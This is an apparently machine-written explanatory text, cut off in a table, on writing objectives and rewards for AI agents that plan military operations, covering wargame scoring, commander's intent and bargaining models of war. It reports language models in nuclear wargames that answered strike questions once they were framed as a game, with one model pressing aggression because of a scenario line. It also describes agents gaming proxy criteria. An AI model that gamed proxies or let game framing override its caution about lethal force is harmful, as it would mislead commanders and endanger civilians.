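# Specifying objectives and rewards for agents that plan military operations

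## What an objective is, and why war has no win condition

A planning agent is software that proposes or chooses courses of action, here for a military force. Some planning agents learn by trial and error in a simulator, some search through moves and countermoves, and some are language models given their goal in words. All of them need an objective specification, which consists of all the rewards, constraints, stopping rules and written goals that tell the agent what to pursue and what to avoid. The designer of a chess program can copy most of this from the rulebook. A military operation has no rulebook, so a commander's staff and their engineers have to write the objective themselves, and the agent plans for what they wrote, including their mistakes.

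### States, actions and rewards

The most exact vocabulary for objectives comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and receiving feedback. At each step the agent observes a *state*, such as the position and strength of every known unit, and picks an *action*, such as moving a battalion. The simulator returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and an *episode* is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

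That total usually gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Counting from step *t*, it is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

The discount factor, γ, is part of the objective because it sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an agent acts once an hour and earns a reward of 1 if a position still stands at hour 72. At the first decision, that reward is worth γ⁷¹, which is about 0.49 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.0006 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 0.01 for hitting a truck in the first hour therefore outweighs the reward for holding the position.

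The scheme rests on what researchers call the reward hypothesis, the assumption that maximizing the expected sum of one number can capture whatever people mean by goals and purposes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves open whether this is true, since the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a designer who encodes a goal as a reward has to assume that any two outcomes are comparable and that the values at stake share a common measure. Some commanders hold that no number of destroyed tanks makes up for a massacre, or cannot rank two bad outcomes, and a single reward does not express either position.

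### Wins, points and prompts

This assumption does little harm in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. The program received a score only at the end of each game, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Lost pieces affected the score only if they changed the result. AlphaZero's neural network learned to estimate the expected score from any position. In a game without draws, an estimate of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning.

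Go programs trained only to win play slack moves at the end of won games, because they value every winning final position equally, whatever the margin in points. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program on a small 9×9 board to maximize the point difference. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, one of the co-authors. Several times, it lost from a balanced position because it tried for a bigger margin instead of settling for a narrow win. The training target may well explain this, as Pasqualini and colleagues suggest, but the program also stopped improving early and ended up weaker than a comparable one trained on wins, so some of the defeats may reflect its weaker play overall.

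Defence engineers have borrowed the Go scheme directly. Ganger and Leal (2022), in *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments*, built a game in which two sides pass units of intelligence to a receiver and jam each other's channels. The reward at the end is only the sign of the score difference. Red starts with half a point, so it wins any game that would otherwise be a draw. Delivering one more unit than the opponent earns the same reward as delivering five more. Moving and transmitting drain each actor's health, but the reward does not depend on how much health remains when the game ends.

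Most wargame designers care about margins and losses, and they use *victory points*, which are numbers assigned to features of the outcome. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) lists the points for a simulated battle called TigerClaw. Blue gets +10 for each unit that crosses a dry river bed and −10 for each that retreats back across it, then +10 for each Red unit it destroys and −10 for each unit it loses. A one-for-one exchange of units therefore scores zero, whatever the units are and wherever they stood. On a second map, the designers kept the points for losses but dropped those for ground to encourage Blue to defend.

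Points and wins can also sit in one formula, and then their relative size matters a great deal. In the strategy-game study *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) the reward at each step is

$$r_t = 10z_t + 0.3h_t + 0.2b_t + 0.6a_t + 0.5u_t$$

where *z* is the final win or loss signal and the other terms count resource gathering, construction orders, attacks and orders for combat units. Winning instead of losing is worth 20 points. Before discounting, 34 extra attacks on the enemy are worth 20.4, and the attack term ignores whether an attack did any damage. The study itself concedes that the added terms "need not rank policies identically to win rate".

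Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, object to this kind of balancing altogether. Their modified AlphaZero needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and on a sample game it learned optimal play in about the same time as the original. A staff officer might well find it easier to rank outcomes than to assign them numerical values. But the ranking still has to cover every pair of outcomes, and it does not determine how much risk of disaster to accept for a better chance of success.

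The person who sets a language model's task writes the goal as text and supplies no rewards, though the model's developers may have used rewards in training. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. A game ended when the balance of "territory", a stand-in for strategic advantage of any kind, reached 5.0 in either direction. Surrender, simultaneous all-out nuclear war or a 40-turn limit could also end it. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and all 21 games produced a winner. Payne describes these victory conditions as deliberately artificial.

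The wording of the scenario also shaped the objective. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 played the aggressor and cited a line from its instructions, "this opportunity may not come again", as a reason to press its advantage at once. The line worked as part of the goal even though it had no number attached.

A written rule can also make an appalling outcome count as an outright win. In the game used by *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If Alpha launches them, it destroys Beta and wins the game, which then ends. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study answered when the question was framed as a game.

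### Why an operation has no final whistle

Governments fight for political aims, such as the return of a province or a better position in negotiations, and a force can destroy everything in front of it without advancing those aims. Officers try to connect military action to the political aim by stating an *end state*, the conditions a commander must bring about for the operation to count as done. They add a *commander's intent*, a short statement of purpose and end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. Both are written in prose, without a rule for scoring outcomes against them.

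The enemy also helps decide when the fighting stops. A checkmated player has no further moves, but a government that has lost a brigade can fight on with other forces, in another place or at a later time. In Korea the two sides negotiated for two years while they fought, and the armistice of 1953 stopped the shooting without a peace treaty. Recording that outcome as +1, 0 or −1 would require the designer to make a political judgement. When both sides must agree to stop, they are partly bargaining, and a payoff in which one side's gain is always the other's loss describes the operation badly.

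Military success comes in degrees, and its value keeps changing after the fighting ends. Destroying a bridge to stop a column of tanks will also stop ambulances and grain trucks for years. In reinforcement learning, an episode ends in a final state, after which the agent receives no more rewards. The designer must either forecast later effects and include them in the last reward or leave them out.

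*Rules of engagement*, the orders that define when, where, against whom and with what force a unit may fight, limit force throughout an operation, as does the law of war. In a sum of rewards, however, a large gain on the third day can offset a violation on the first.

Small missions can have win conditions. "Hold the bridge until 06:00" is about as clear as checkmate, and an agent that plans only at that level may need nothing more. But somebody chose the bridge and the hour to serve a larger purpose, and if the enemy crosses by another route at 05:00, the agent can satisfy the order while the purpose fails.

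### Goodman, Risi and Lucas on wargames

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned a study of whether the techniques behind champion game-playing programs would carry over to its own wargames, the simulated conflicts that defence organizations use to test plans, forces and equipment. The study, *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), compares the features of commercial wargames with those of the games AI researchers prefer. Chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, the games behind the best-known results, all end in a win or a loss (or, in chess, a draw). The two commercial wargames it compares, *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations* and *Flashpoint Campaigns*, use a scale of victory points. In this respect, the old Atari arcade games, which keep a running score, are closer to a wargame than StarCraft II is.

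The sides in a wargame may have different win conditions, so one side's failure need not be the other's success. This asymmetry also makes self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, harder to use, because a policy that has learned to play Blue is a poor substitute for a Red side with different forces and aims. Win conditions can also change during a campaign. For example, a player attacking a strategic location may be ordered to fall back and reinforce another front. Objectives do not change this way in any of the benchmark games that Goodman and colleagues examined.

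Wargames are also multi-objective, meaning that a player seeks a particular outcome while keeping casualties and economic cost low. Designers commonly combine these objectives into victory points. The study's main warning is that this mapping onto one scale may be unsatisfactory, and that a poor balance can lead to "unexpected (and implausible) AI behaviour". The points also reflect the designer's own ideas of how to win, which discourages the agent from exploring others and defeats the purpose of a wargame meant to find new tactics. The study describes an alternative in which the objectives are left unweighted and the search is for a range of policies, each best for a different trade-off. One policy might save lives and fuel, while another destroys more of the enemy but loses more lives and uses more fuel.

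The same study says that human players tend to play the game instead of the problem. On the last turn they gamble everything on victory, although in reality this would leave their forces exposed to whatever the enemy did next. Goodman and colleagues consider AI agents particularly prone to this unless someone specifies the reward carefully. They report no experiment on the point, but the mechanism is fairly clear from the formula for total reward, which counts nothing after the last turn and so doesn't penalize an agent for leaving its forces exposed.

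### A river crossing

In a fictional example with invented numbers, Blue must keep a Red brigade from crossing a river for 72 hours while the two governments hold talks. Blue's planning agent has four candidate plans.

| Plan | Chance of holding | Red vehicles destroyed | Blue deaths | Civilian deaths | Chance of Red escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 0.90 | 60 | 4 | 40 | 0.20 |
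| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 0.85 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 0.05 |
| C: hold with troops only | 0.70 | 25 | 20 | 1 | 0.03 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 0.92 | 45 | 5 | 10 | 0.40 |

The first and last columns are probabilities, and the three in between are expected numbers. *Escalation* means an increase in the intensity or scope of the conflict that at least one side regards as significant.

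The first column can't serve as a win condition, because Blue is holding the river for the sake of the talks, and the talks could collapse over a strike that kept every Red vehicle on the far bank. It is also unclear whether destroyed Red vehicles are a gain, a by-product or a provocation. If they count as a gain, no plan matches or beats another in all five columns, so ranking the four plans requires judgements that Blue's staff have not yet made.

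The staff would do well to make these choices in order, because each depends on the earlier ones. First they state the political aim and the end state precisely enough to score a plan against them. Next they choose the form of the payoff, either a win rate or a bargaining payoff in which both sides can gain or lose together. Then they set the measures of progress, the rules of engagement and the escalation limits, and decide how to weigh military advantage against civilian harm and Blue's own losses, often with a weighted sum. If the agent learns in a simulator, they may also add intermediate rewards to speed up learning. They then test the specification before anyone relies on it, and can check for problems suggested by the record of earlier agents in defence reinforcement-learning studies and in wargames between language models. Finally, they revise it when the talks or the fighting change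 what Blue is trying to achieve.

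## Stating the political aim and end state so that an agent can be scored on them

Armed forces already have a procedure for turning a government's purpose into a platoon's task. It starts with the political aim and moves through strategic objectives, a military end state, criteria for ending the operation and a commander's intent. Officers designed it for other officers, who have years of training and a fair idea of what their superiors would tolerate. A planning agent may have much less of both, so whoever writes its objective has to identify what those officers were supplying themselves and write it down.

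### From the political aim to the military end state

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz treated war as an instrument of policy. The political aim determines what the fighting is for and how much effort it deserves. He argued that once the effort exceeds the value of the aim, the government should give up the aim and make peace. An agent can follow that advice only if its objective accounts for both the value of the political aim and the effort spent. If the objective includes only the military goal, the agent has no basis for concluding that the goal no longer justifies the effort.

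Governments rarely publish such a value. A cabinet announces an aim, such as a lasting settlement on the border, and ministers and senior officers agree on strategic objectives that serve it, such as keeping a disputed province out of enemy hands. One level down, planners translate national guidance into activities that achieve the objectives and the military end state, according to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the American manual on joint planning. The military end state is narrower than the political aim because force can push a brigade out of a province, but keeping the province quiet afterwards takes diplomats, police and money.

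A general brings other knowledge to this guidance. She has probably met the minister, and she knows which allies are nervous. She would hesitate to flatten a town that her government hopes to administer next year, even if the end state reads only "no enemy forces in the province". An agent scored only on that sentence gains nothing by sparing the town. Whoever writes the objective has to include sparing the town, along with everything else the general would have considered unprompted, and it is hard to know when that list is complete.

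### When the operation may stop

*Termination criteria* are the standards a situation must meet before the force may end its operation. Under American joint doctrine, the president or the secretary of defense has traditionally approved them. The *Campaign Planning Primer* (2010), a handbook for planning staffs, lists termination before end state, objectives and effects. That order makes sense because planners need to know what ending their government would accept before they can tell which final conditions to aim for.

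An end state such as "the province is secure" needs criteria that an observer can check, for example thirty days without an attack on a police post and local patrols in all six districts. A commander who meets both criteria on a Friday but hears that an enemy column is due on Saturday will keep the troops where they are. If a learning agent's episode ends on Friday, the column has no effect on its reward. The agent could also meet the first criterion by pulling the police out of the posts that attract attacks. Leaving the criteria out is no safer, because the agent then keeps fighting as long as fighting earns more reward.

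### Commander's intent and the task

ADP 6-0 (2019), the US Army's manual on mission command, relies heavily on the commander's intent, which the Army usually writes as a purpose, key tasks and an end state. Suppose a company has orders to seize a hill so that the battalion can use the road below, but finds on arrival that the enemy has moved to the next hill. Seizing the first hill would no longer make the road usable, so a competent captain follows the purpose and goes for the second hill.

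The captain can do this because she and her commander have similar training. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) describes a commander who draws on experience to visualize how friendly forces, enemy forces and the battlespace will interact over time, and then explains that vision to the staff. Readers with similar experience can reconstruct much of it from a few sentences. An agent trained in a simulator has only the variables its designers gave it, and the phrase "so that the battalion can use the road" affects its choices only if the state of the road affects its reward.

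The amount of detail in a task depends on who receives it. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, point to *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of naming the task and letting the subordinate decide how to do it. A robot without planning intelligence may need every action broken into steps it can execute directly. A planning agent falls between the two because it can work out the steps itself, but it does so for the objective it has been given.

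Engineers can easily give an agent a military method without its purpose. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, taught eight simulated marines in the game StarCraft II to carry out an envelopment, in which one group holds the enemy's attention from the front while another attacks from the side. They encoded the doctrine as separate starting positions for the two groups and, in one version, a fixed route up to first contact. The reward was 10 for each enemy killed, plus 200 for killing all eight. Basak and colleagues explain that armies often envelop an enemy to seize ground or cut off a retreat, but the agents earned no reward for either. They also report that agents performed better with the doctrine than without it. This is useful evidence about training, but the agents' goal was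 still to kill every enemy.

### Orders that a machine can read

Researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to turn written orders and statements of intent into data. Hieb and Schade (2007) noted that there was no well-established method for modelling command intent. They worked on *battle management languages*, which are formal languages for orders and reports built around who does what, where, when and why. Such a language must be unambiguous enough for automatic processing yet expressive enough to state a commander's goals.

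Tolk and colleagues set out what a language of this kind must be able to express, and their examples show how much ordinary orders leave unspecified. In "who does what where", "where" could mean the unit's location or the place where its action takes effect. A prohibition such as "do not cross phase line alpha" must be given to a machine as a separate "negative task". Objectives can be things to accomplish or things to avoid, and "march from A to B avoiding C" contains both.

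Conditions about the operation itself are the hardest, in their view. For example, "The logistical situation is sufficient to enable the attack" means there is enough fuel and ammunition. The fuel needed depends on the terrain, the weather and the type of operation, and the ammunition needed depends on the enemy and on how well trained one's own soldiers are. A logistics officer makes this estimate routinely, but for a machine to make it, someone has to write a function with thresholds.

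Shared vocabulary doesn't solve the problem either. One system may measure a breakthrough by the forces remaining in the objective area and another by the ratio of combat power at the end of the battle. Both measures fit the word "breakthrough", but they can give different winners for the same battle. Tolk and colleagues conclude that the formula must be sent with the order and that soldiers should define it. This is close to a minimum requirement for a planning agent, because the agent will optimize that formula.

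Per Gustavsson of the Swedish defence company Saab made the most detailed attempt to formalize intent itself. *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (Gustavsson, 2009) links orders to actions, actions to effects and effects to an end state. *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues, 2009) offers the model as a contribution to two military data standards then in preparation.

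In Gustavsson's worked example, a commander wants Skavsta airport in Sweden to be operative and usable by friendly aircraft, and out of reach of direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars. The formal version has three lines, each with a place and a start time:

- a status report gives the airport as operational;
- a status report gives the friendly aircraft there as operational;
- no event report records mortar fire at the airport.

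Direct fire and missiles are missing, perhaps only to save space on a slide. The third line also subtly weakens the commander's requirement, from an airport that mortars *could not* affect to one where nobody reports mortar fire. The line would still be satisfied if an enemy battery were waiting for the first transport plane, or if the airport had no observers.

Gustavsson also adds *expressives*, which the Army's format lacks. These describe the commander's style in matters such as risk, ethics, diplomacy and the use of force. The example gives an illustrative chance of suppressing the mortars in each of six ways.

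| What happens to the enemy company | Using a mechanized infantry company | Using two Gripen fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt it | 60% | 20% |
| Divert it | 40% | 10% |

A commander who prefers little violence rules out the first row, which lowers the best available chance of success from 90% to 60%. Subordinates normally learn such preferences by working for a commander. If the preference is written down, a superior can see that it lowers the chance by 30 percentage points and ask whether that is justified.

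Recent work in reinforcement learning compresses intent much further. *AI Fire Support Officer*, a South Korean study (Lee, Eom and colleagues, 2026), trained an agent to choose the type and amount of ammunition for each target. The commander's "desired effect" is one number, the damage the target should suffer. Reward is highest when the damage matches that number exactly, and it falls twice as fast for too little damage as for too much. Breaking a rule about ammunition adds a penalty of −1. In simulation, the agent came within the permitted margin in 90.5% of cases when it also learned from expert-level data, against 86.7% for the best rival method. It never used a forbidden type of ammunition on a target, but it broke the limits on what each unit could fire about 2% of the time.

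This is a better objective than points per kill, because excess damage counts against the agent. But the commander must first convert the purpose into a damage figure, which is difficult. If the purpose is to keep an artillery battery from firing for an hour while a convoy passes, the commander must decide how much damage would achieve that. The agent can't propose smoke or a different road, because its only actions are choices of ammunition.

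### Goal functions and the people who answer for them

*Telling autonomous systems what to do* (Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, 2018), by a Dutch group associated with the research organization TNO, argues that nobody can write procedures for every situation an autonomous machine might meet, because there are too many combinations of situation and action. It proposes that people instead supply *goal functions*, which specify the utility of every possible outcome of the machine's actions.

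Elands, Huizing and colleagues, also at TNO, turned this into a division of labour in 2019. The legislature writes an ethical goal function for military operations in general, which includes the laws of war. The government and military authorities set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for a particular mission. The commander then writes a mission goal function that complies with all of these. The machine calculates the best course of action and explains it, and the commander approves or vetoes it. If something goes wrong, a court can examine the functions and explanations to establish who is responsible.

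Their complaint about present practice is fair. Commanders translate goals into effects and actions qualitatively, so staffs often end up measuring effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped. When engineers automate part of the process, such as estimating collateral damage, their choices may influence commanders without anyone noticing. A parliamentary committee, an ally or a judge can at least inspect an explicit objective function.

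The proposal replaces predefined end states with weighted goals, but a weighted sum by itself doesn't define when the operation is finished, so someone would have to add termination criteria. The machine must also combine uncertain outcomes into one figure, and Elands and colleagues mention both the average and the worst case as options. A plan with a small chance of disaster can rank first on the average and last on the worst case, so the objective should also specify which one to use.

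The rule on overrides is more worrying. Anyone who overrides a plan derived from the goal function is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or military authorities, and may have to justify the decision in court. A commander who sees a problem that the function's writers missed would then take a personal risk by acting on it, which gives her a reason to let the plan go ahead. Elands and colleagues suggest hard-coding some rules as red lines, accepting some loss of utility, and they say their claims still need validation.

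### Why governments leave aims vague

Stating the aim formally also has a political drawback, as the 2011 air campaign over Libya illustrates. In March the UN Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with ten members in favour and five abstaining, including Russia, China and Germany. In April NATO's foreign ministers set three conditions for ending the campaign: attacks on civilians had to stop, the regime's forces had to return to their bases, and humanitarian aid had to get through. That same month the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Muammar Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine Libya's future with him in power. NATO ended the operation on 31 October, eleven days after his death.

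A goal function for that campaign would have needed a value for a Libya in which civilians were safe and Gaddafi still governed. Scoring that outcome high would have contradicted the three leaders, and scoring it low might have lost the abstentions that let the resolution pass. The vague wording allowed governments with different aims to cooperate for seven months, but it hurt them later, when Russia and China cited Libya as a reason to oppose resolutions on Syria.

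Gustavsson treats full "common intent", with no discrepancy between the participants, as an idealization. His workable version covers one operation, bounded in space and time, and the participants may keep different goals outside it. So a coalition can agree on a test for one airport without agreeing on who should govern the country.

However, vague wording takes on a specific meaning once an agent plans with it. An engineer picks a threshold, or a language model adopts one interpretation, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with a line of scene-setting in Payne's wargames. Giving a language model the commander's paragraph avoids the formal grammar, and the model may well fill gaps more sensibly than a simulator-trained agent could. But what it fills in comes from its training, and nobody in the chain of command has approved it. Anyone checking the resulting plan still needs a test.

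The stronger case is for stating the aim precisely at the level where the agent plans, leaving it vague above that level, and listing the situations in which the agent must ask. A government can leave open whether it would accept Gaddafi in office, provided that the agent hands the decision back to a named person when it matters. Asking takes time, and in a fast operation the answer may come too late, but the alternative is to let whoever configured the software make policy.

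### The intent for the river crossing

Blue's commander in the fictional river crossing might write the following.

> Blue is holding the river so that its government can negotiate without a Red brigade on Blue's bank. The force will deny the crossing sites for 72 hours, spare the town's hospital and water supply, and avoid giving Red a reason to leave the talks. At the end, the Red brigade is still on the far bank, the governments are still talking or have signed an agreement, and Blue can go on defending the river.

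The staff turns the last sentence into a success test with three parts, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false:

$$S = H \times T \times F$$

*H* is 1 if no Red unit of company size or larger has stood on Blue's bank. *T* is 1 if the delegations have met in the past 24 hours or have signed. *F* is 1 if at least two of Blue's three battalions can still fight. Multiplying the parts prevents success on one from making up for failure on another.

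The new test changes the ranking of the plans. We assume, crudely, that escalation always ends the talks and nothing else does, that escalation is independent of whether Blue holds, and that *F* is 1 throughout.

| Plan | Chance of holding | Chance of no escalation | Chance that *S* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
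| C: hold with troops only | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Plan D has the best chance of holding the river and the worst chance of achieving what the commander asked for.

The stopping rule ends the operation at hour 72, or earlier if the governments sign an agreement or Blue's government orders a halt. If the governments sign, the staff applies the test immediately, because an agent with an agreement at hour 30 would otherwise have to keep the operation going for another 42 hours to receive its reward. If the talks collapse, the agent proposes no new attacks, the troops stay in position and the commander decides how important the river now is.

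The staff also lists four end states that it will not accept, whatever the value of *S*:

- Blue ground troops are on Red's territory.
- The town's hospital or water supply is out of action.
- Every bridge needs more than six months of repairs.
- Fighting has spread beyond the river sector.

Plan B passes the third item only if the engineers drop single spans and leave the piers standing, a detail the original plan left out. Plan D can pass the whole list if the fighting stays local, because its aircraft return long before hour 72. A list of end states covers only the final situation, so a ban on strikes across the border has to go into the rules of engagement.

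This leaves out much of what the commander meant. She wanted Blue to negotiate from a secure position, but *T* is 1 even if Red's delegation turns up each morning and stalls. She wrote 72 hours because she expected the talks to last that long, and if they run to hour 80, the agent's job ends eight hours too soon. Tolk and colleagues want command languages to express relative times as well as fixed ones. George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)*, a research project on machine-readable intent, uses a logic of time intervals to reason about them. The staff could therefore write "until the talks end", but they would then have no fixed period to stock ammunition for.

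*H* can be wrong in both directions. It doesn't count three Red platoons crossing at different places, but it does count a Red medical company crossing under a truce to collect the wounded. If a Red company forces its way across at hour 50, *S* becomes 0 permanently, so the agent gains nothing from further effort. A battalion commander who had read the first sentence of the intent would fall back to the next ridge and delay the brigade there to give the negotiators another day.

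## Choosing between a win rate and a bargaining payoff

The success test for the river crossing gives Blue a score of 1 or 0 and assigns no value to Red's outcome. But Blue can pass only if Red's delegation keeps coming to the talks, and Red's government will send delegates only while it prefers negotiating to fighting. So the staff has to decide whether the agent should treat Red only as an opponent to beat or also as a government with its own reasons to stop fighting.

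### Zero-sum payoffs and self-play

In a *zero-sum* game the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. Win rates work the same way because their total is fixed. If Blue wins 60% of the time, Red wins 40%. In a *general-sum* game the total varies, and some outcomes are better or worse for everyone.

Zero-sum payoffs make two-player self-play much simpler. Red's value is always the negative of Blue's, so the program needs only one number for each position. Sound self-play methods approach a *minimax* strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced game, a player with such a strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The designer therefore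 doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's habits or wishes.

That guarantee no longer holds when players can gain by cooperating. Countless conventions for working together may exist, and an agent that has only met copies of itself can learn ones that nobody else uses. For example, Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent trained from scratch in a game with free conversation would almost certainly not learn to speak English.

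### Coercion and the power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, from *coercion*, which uses the threat of pain to make the enemy choose to comply. Two armies cannot both overpower each other, but two countries can both hurt each other. Neither country's suffering reduces the other's, so a zero-sum payoff cannot represent their losses.

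Coercion also needs conditions that brute force does not. The enemy must understand what will bring on the violence and believe that complying will prevent it, and the coercer must know what the enemy treasures. Schelling argues that the two sides' interests must not be absolutely opposed, because they can bargain only if the coercer values the enemy's pain much less than what the enemy could do instead.

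In his prison example, success means many people behind bars if the purpose is to keep criminals off the streets, but few if the purpose is to deter crime. Similarly, an agent that earns points for each target it destroys has no reason to prefer a threat that works without a strike.

### The bargaining range

War costs both sides something, so they could both do better by agreeing in advance on the division they expect to fight their way to. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out to explain why they sometimes don't. In his model, two states dispute a prize worth 1. Blue can receive a share *x* in a settlement, leaving 1 − *x* for Red. If they fight, Blue wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and each side pays a cost *c*. For states that are neutral about risk, war is worth

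$$p - c_{\text{Blue}} \ \text{ to Blue} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - p - c_{\text{Red}} \ \text{ to Red.}$$

Both therefore prefer a settlement to war whenever

$$p - c_{\text{Blue}} < x < p + c_{\text{Red}}$$

The *bargaining range* is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose Blue wins with probability 0.6, and war costs Blue 0.10 and Red 0.15. War is then worth 0.50 to Blue and 0.25 to Red, so both prefer any settlement that gives Blue a share between 0.50 and 0.75. The width of the range, 0.25, is the sum of the two costs.

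The costs are expressed as fractions of the prize's value. A cost of 0.10 means Blue would give up a tenth of the prize to avoid the fighting, so the same casualties are a higher cost when the prize is worth less.

Fearon assumes that neither government prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff, and that the states can divide the prize. The second assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that both sides would still gain by drawing lots for such a prize at the odds they would face in a war, because a lottery destroys nothing. However, the loser could refuse to accept the result.

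### The same case scored as a game

If Blue's agent receives the usual scores for a game, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a settlement, fighting has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, so the agent fights. A settlement that gave Blue 0.6 of the prize would have been worth 0.60 to Blue and 0.40 to Red, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 from fighting.

The scores leave out both the terms of the settlement and the costs of war. If the designer corrects only the terms, a 0.6 share scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 = +0.2, the same as fighting. Blue's cost of 0.10 becomes 0.2 on this scale, because scores run from −1 to +1 while shares of the prize run from 0 to 1. Subtracting that cost lowers the score for fighting to 0, so the agent takes the deal.

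The same scoring can make an agent far too willing to settle. If Blue's chance of winning falls to 0.4, fighting scores −0.2, so the agent prefers any settlement, even one that leaves Blue with 5% of the prize. War would still have been worth 30% of the prize to Blue after subtracting its cost.

### Why bargains fail

An agent with a bargaining payoff may still choose war. One reason is private information, which governments have reasons to hide or misrepresent. Fearon describes how, before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without giving away its plans, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe Japan anyway. In the numerical example, if Red thinks its own chance of winning is 0.7 while Blue still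 thinks its own is 0.6, Red values war at 0.55 and Blue values it at 0.50. Those values add up to more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both.

Uncertainty about costs can make risking war the best policy even for an agent with the right payoff. Suppose Blue knows only that Red's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.30. Blue can make one demand, which Red accepts or answers with war. Red always accepts a demand of 0.60. It fights over a demand of 0.70 if its cost is below 0.10, which happens one time in three. On average, that demand still gives Blue

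$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.70 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.50 \approx 0.63$$

No other demand gives Blue a higher payoff. The agent accepts a one-in-three chance of war for an extra 3% of the prize. A government that finds this reckless would have to penalize war more heavily or limit the risk directly.

*Commitment problems* arise when both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one would have reason to break it. If Blue wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when Red does, Blue needs a share of at least 0.65 to hold back, but Red will hold back only if Blue's share is at most 0.60, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause war by themselves, but they narrow the range of deals both sides would keep and make other problems harder to solve.

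Powell traces several commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become stronger would like to promise restraint, but once it is stronger it will want better terms. In one of his models, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If the future counts almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks now whenever

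$$\Delta(1 - d) > d$$

With *d* at 0.2, an expected shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The discount factor in the agent's objective therefore affects whether it fights a preventive war.

Concessions can shift power too. Fearon cites Finland's refusal in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A river bank is a similar prize, since whoever holds it is better placed for the next fight.

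Other political scientists question how much these theories explain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance decides individual cases. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticize the commitment theories for failing to explain how fighting leads to peace. A planning agent can use the models to compare payoffs, but not to forecast reliably when Red will fight or stop.

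### How researchers score Diplomacy

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A power wins alone if it controls 18. Players give their orders simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence, so allies matter. Most of the research described here uses the "no-press" version, in which players cannot exchange messages and can signal only through their moves.

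Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, collected more than 150,000 human games, of which about 60% ended in a draw. The value of a draw is therefore a large part of any agent's objective. Under strict winner-takes-all scoring it is worth nothing, and a player with no hope of 18 centres has nothing to lose. Other rules divide the points equally among survivors, in proportion to their centres, or in proportion to the squares of their centres. This last rule, *sum-of-squares* scoring, gives player *i* with *C*ᵢ centres

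$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

For a four-way draw, the rules give the following shares.

| Centres held | Equal split | Proportional | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
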